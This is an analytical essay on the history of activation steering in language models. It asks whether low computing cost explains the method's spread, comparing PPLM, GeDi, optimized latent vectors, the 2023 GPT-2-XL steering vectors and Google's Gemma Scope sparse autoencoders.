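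## Does low cost explain why steering spread?

Low cost helps explain which models researchers steered and how so many university teams could join in, but it doesn't explain the timing. In 2019, a team could have made a steering vector for GPT-2-XL for less than a cent, but the method didn't appear until 2023.

### What the claim predicts

Low cost helped steering spread in the sense that far fewer teams would have taken part if every experiment had cost $100,000, even with the same models, ideas and public interest. That is hard to dispute, but cheap electricity helped in the same sense. A stronger claim is that low cost explains why steering spread while similar methods did not.

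If low cost explains why steering spread, research should increase soon after companies release free models and tools. There should be less of it where access is expensive, and an expensive method should spread more slowly than a cheap one that does a similar job.

A free model can lead to steering research within days, but only if somebody already has an idea to try on it. Panickssery published results on Llama 2 ten days after Meta released it, but GPT-2-XL had been free for more than three years before anyone steered it with a pair of prompts. Several of the specialized libraries came out after the first steering papers, so they cannot have prompted that early work.

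The evidence better supports the prediction that steering experiments would be rarer on models that are expensive to access. Wehner and colleagues found that most experiments in their survey used models with 3 to 10 billion weights, and that Anthropic was the only group to experiment on a proprietary frontier model. Teams also choose small models for their speed and the tools that work with them, so hardware prices don't fully explain this pattern.

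Researchers don't do everything they can afford. Only 35 percent of the papers in the same survey report whether steering changed the model's general capabilities, even though running all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions at 150 tokens each, on a model with 7 billion weights would take about ten minutes and cost 33 cents.

### Plug and Play Language Models

The best test of the stronger claim is PPLM, an earlier method that was also free to use. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced it in December 2019 in *Plug and Play Language Models*, where they steered a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights by changing its activations.

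Much of what helped steering in 2023 was already in place when Uber's AI lab developed PPLM in 2019. PPLM used a free model, and its two lead authors were graduate students on summer internships at the lab. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) recommended PPLM to researchers who lacked the hardware to train large models. The team released the code, an online demo and a Colab notebook, and worked with Hugging Face to add PPLM to the company's standard library.

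PPLM needs an attribute model, a small program that estimates how likely a text is to have the desired trait. For a topic, this can be a list of words, which requires no training. For positive or negative sentiment, the team trained a one-layer classifier with about 1,000 adjustable numbers per class.

Before choosing each token, the software runs GPT-2 and scores the likely continuation with the attribute model. It then works backward to find which changes to GPT-2's activations would raise the score. The activations it changes are the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. If H is this store, ΔH the change to it and a the desired trait, each update is

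$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\left\|\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)\right\|^{\gamma}}$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH, α sets the size of the step and γ controls how far the software evens out large and small gradients. After 3 to 10 updates, the software runs GPT-2 again with the changed store, picks a token and starts over for the next one. If it only raised the score, the output could turn into "great great great great great", so the method also keeps GPT-2's predictions close to its ordinary ones.

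PPLM worked fairly well. Across seven topics, human judges rated 11.1 percent of the texts generated without it as on topic, compared with 46.9 percent when PPLM changed the activations. The share rose to 51.7 percent when the software also generated several texts and kept the one with the best score.

PPLM has to repeat the updates at every token because the best change depends on what the model has written so far. A steering vector relies on the simpler assumption that one direction works for many texts. A researcher who accepts this can compute the direction once and needs no gradients.

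The repeated updates made PPLM slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token on GPT-2-XL with ten updates per token, compared with 0.060 seconds for the ordinary model. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes more than five minutes instead of six seconds and costs 17 cents at $2 an hour. The same 17 cents would pay for a Llama 2 steering vector that a team could reuse in every later answer. Generating fifty PPLM answers one after another would take more than four hours, so a student could easily afford a demonstration but would wait a long time to compare many settings.

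### One vector for each sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, came closer to the later method. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and asked whether a single added vector could make it write a chosen sentence word for word. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they looked for the vector

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

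that makes the whole sentence most probable. They started with a random vector, added it to the activations and improved it by gradient descent while the model's weights stayed fixed. When they added the finished vector in a middle layer, GPT-2 reproduced nearly every sentence perfectly from just a start marker.

Each sentence needed its own search, because the vector had to encode that sentence's exact words. To change sentiment, the researchers found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. This is the mean-difference formula, applied to vectors found by gradient descent instead of activations the model computes anyway. Once they had also found the vector for "the desserts were very bland", applying the difference at a strength of 1.5 changed the sentence to "the desserts were very tasty". This method rewrote existing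 sentences, while the 2023 method could steer whatever the model wrote next.

Assuming ten seconds of gradient descent per sentence, the 200 vectors would take 33 minutes and cost about $1.10.

| Method | Model | When it needs gradients | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | GPT-2-XL | Up to 10 times per token | 17 cents per 100-token answer |
| Subramani and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Many times per sentence | $1.10 for a sentiment direction |
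| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Never | Far less than a cent per vector |

A one-dollar expense would not have stopped a university team, but the time and effort that steering saved might have mattered in 2023. A researcher could test an idea in seconds without writing any code for gradient descent.

The best first-hand evidence that slow computation limited adoption concerns an even earlier version, a 2019 project that steered LSTMs, an older type of language model. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) says the search for vectors was very slow and hard to speed up with a GPU, and that this reduced adoption. The 2022 version was more efficient because it added the vector at one layer and one position. In explaining the later boom, Subramani puts more weight on the models, which had become more capable and had better internal representations by the time steering toward concepts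 "took off".

### Where the follow-up went

PPLM drew considerable attention. One public list of language-model papers shows 443 citations for the paper by Dathathri and colleagues. By mid-2024, 1,094 people had bookmarked the code and 198 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PPLM*, an entry in an index of open software. These totals don't show whether PPLM spread more slowly than the 2023 methods, because an older paper has had longer to collect citations and counts differ widely between databases. A fair comparison would need yearly figures for all the papers from one database.

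Several prominent successors to PPLM changed the probabilities of the next token instead of the activations. For GeDi, Krause and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to estimate how well each possible next token fits the desired trait, and used its estimates to adjust GPT-2-XL's choices. This took 0.095 seconds per token, about 33 times as fast as PPLM. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues also adjusted probabilities, using a method they considered simple enough to describe in one sentence. FUDGE and PREADD, two of steering's rivals in the toxicity tests, adjust next-token probabilities too. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) still treats PPLM and GeDi as part of one line of research on controlling text.

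Faster methods displaced PPLM, which fits the prediction about costly methods, but their success makes the later return to activations harder to explain by cost. GeDi's smaller model took less than a day to train on one GPU, and its code could guide GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, even though GPT-3's weights were never public. A steering vector takes less computation to make but doesn't work on a closed model. A team that cared only about controlling text at low cost had good reasons to choose either approach.

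Since steering became popular, researchers have also gone back to gradient descent, accepting the extra computing when they had a reason to want the vectors. Google's Gemini team trained its vectors that way, as did Wu and colleagues for the best steering method in AxBench. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* builds on the 2022 approach of Subramani and colleagues for cases where a researcher can't make contrast pairs. If a model behaves badly only on rare inputs, researchers may not know which prompts to collect, but with one example they can still optimize a vector.

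### Sparse autoencoders: what happens when someone else pays

Sparse autoencoders allow a different test because they were expensive at first and then became free for some models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) contrast them with steering vectors and write that the high cost of training a full set of autoencoders limits research outside industry.

Google DeepMind's set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models was expensive to train. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller models and three layers of the largest. The team used over 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations on disk. GPT-3's training took around 3.1 × 10²³ operations. At 50 trillion operations per second per GPU, a fifth of that is about 350,000 GPU-hours, or $700,000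 at $2 an hour, almost twice the estimate for training the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

A single autoencoder is much cheaper. For one with 131,000 features, the team processed a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips. At that speed, the full 8 billion vectors would take about a day and cost $390 at $2 per chip per hour. Computing the activations with Gemma 2 9B could add $1,600. The total of around $2,000 is nearly 12,000 times the price of a Llama 2 steering vector, but a MATS fellow could pay it from one month's computing budget in 2026.

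The cost of sparse autoencoders limited the size of projects more than the number of people interested in the method. Lieberum and colleagues mention a lot of excellent earlier work on smaller models, and note that studies of more modern models usually covered one layer.

Small teams readily used Gemma Scope after Google released it in 2024. *ActivationReasoning* took its Gemma features from it, *Pando* used Gemma 2 partly because Gemma Scope was available, and Wu and colleagues used it in AxBench. Wehner and colleagues point out that an online version lets novices steer features of Gemma 2 2B. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as covering all of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

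These examples show that small teams used the release, but not that small teams published more papers after it, because there is no comparable count from before and after. Interest in sparse autoencoders was already growing, and some of the teams might have trained small ones of their own without the release.

Feng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison within one paper, since they ran a method based on sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 but not on Llama 2 or Qwen 3. The researchers, budget and research question were the same for all three models, so the difference depended on whether someone else had already trained sparse autoencoders for the model. This is one case, but it shows the influence of free resources more clearly than the overall growth of the field does.

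### Rival explanations

When Turner's team dropped gradient descent, steering took less compute and became easier to program, so it's hard to tell which change did more to help it spread. Turner and colleagues advertise both advantages in the first version of their paper, and in a later version they stress that using a single pair of prompts "enables rapid iteration". Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) write that steering methods gained traction as lightweight alternatives to fine-tuning, but "lightweight" could mean either that the methods need little compute or that they are simple.

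Moving from the 2022 method to the 2023 one saved a team about a dollar but removed a whole optimization procedure, which suggests that simplicity and speed mattered more than price. Price seems to have mattered more for sparse autoencoders. They remained complicated, but small teams took them up after Google's release of Gemma Scope removed most of the cost of using them. Price seems to matter when it reaches thousands of dollars, but hardly at all when it is a few cents.

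PPLM and the 2022 work changed topics and sentiment, while Llama 2 Chat gave researchers an assistant's habits to steer. Meta released it on the same day as an ordinary Llama 2 of the same size, which would cost the same to steer. Even so, Panickssery soon switched to the chat version, and Tan and colleagues chose it too. Cost can't explain a choice between two free models of equal size, so the interesting behavior of chat models must have had some influence. That behavior can't have started the work, though, because the GPT-2-XL post came out two months before Llama 2.

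Steering may also have spread because the whole field grew. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about six months after the paper by Subramani and colleagues, and many more people began to study language models. This made it more likely that several groups would find the same method at once, as at least three did in 2023. The cost of making a vector for GPT-2 had hardly changed that year. Growth of the field may be the strongest alternative to the low-cost explanation, and the available counts can't rule it out. Wehner and colleagues found 87 papers, but we would also need to know whether steering's share of all language-model papers grew.

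Striking demonstrations may have helped both activation steering and PPLM, so they don't explain why steering spread more widely. The GPT-2-XL post had memorable examples and a notebook that readers could run. PPLM also had memorable examples, including one in which the model continued a prompt about a chicken as a political story, and Uber's demo let anyone try the method in a browser.

**Safety funding.** The first version of Turner and colleagues' paper lists three of its six authors as affiliated with SERI MATS, an earlier name for MATS. The forum post's credits mention only a grant, so the paper shows a closer link between the GPT-2-XL work and the program. PPLM's lead authors also had paid time and experienced colleagues, but Uber closed its AI lab in 2020. MATS brought in new fellows every few months, and some mentors kept proposing steering projects.

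Funding can explain this continuity better than low computing costs can. It explains the wider spread less well, because the Harvard group developed its own method and two thirds of the papers in the survey had only academic authors. Safety donors may have supported some of those academics, so the split between universities and companies doesn't show how much of the work depended on donor funding.

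Counting the 2022 paper's citations by year is an easy check that could narrow the list of possible causes. Its method has not become much simpler or cheaper since publication, so if citations rose sharply from 2023, better models and a larger field would be the more likely causes. However, some of the citations would come from newer steering papers that mention it only as a predecessor.
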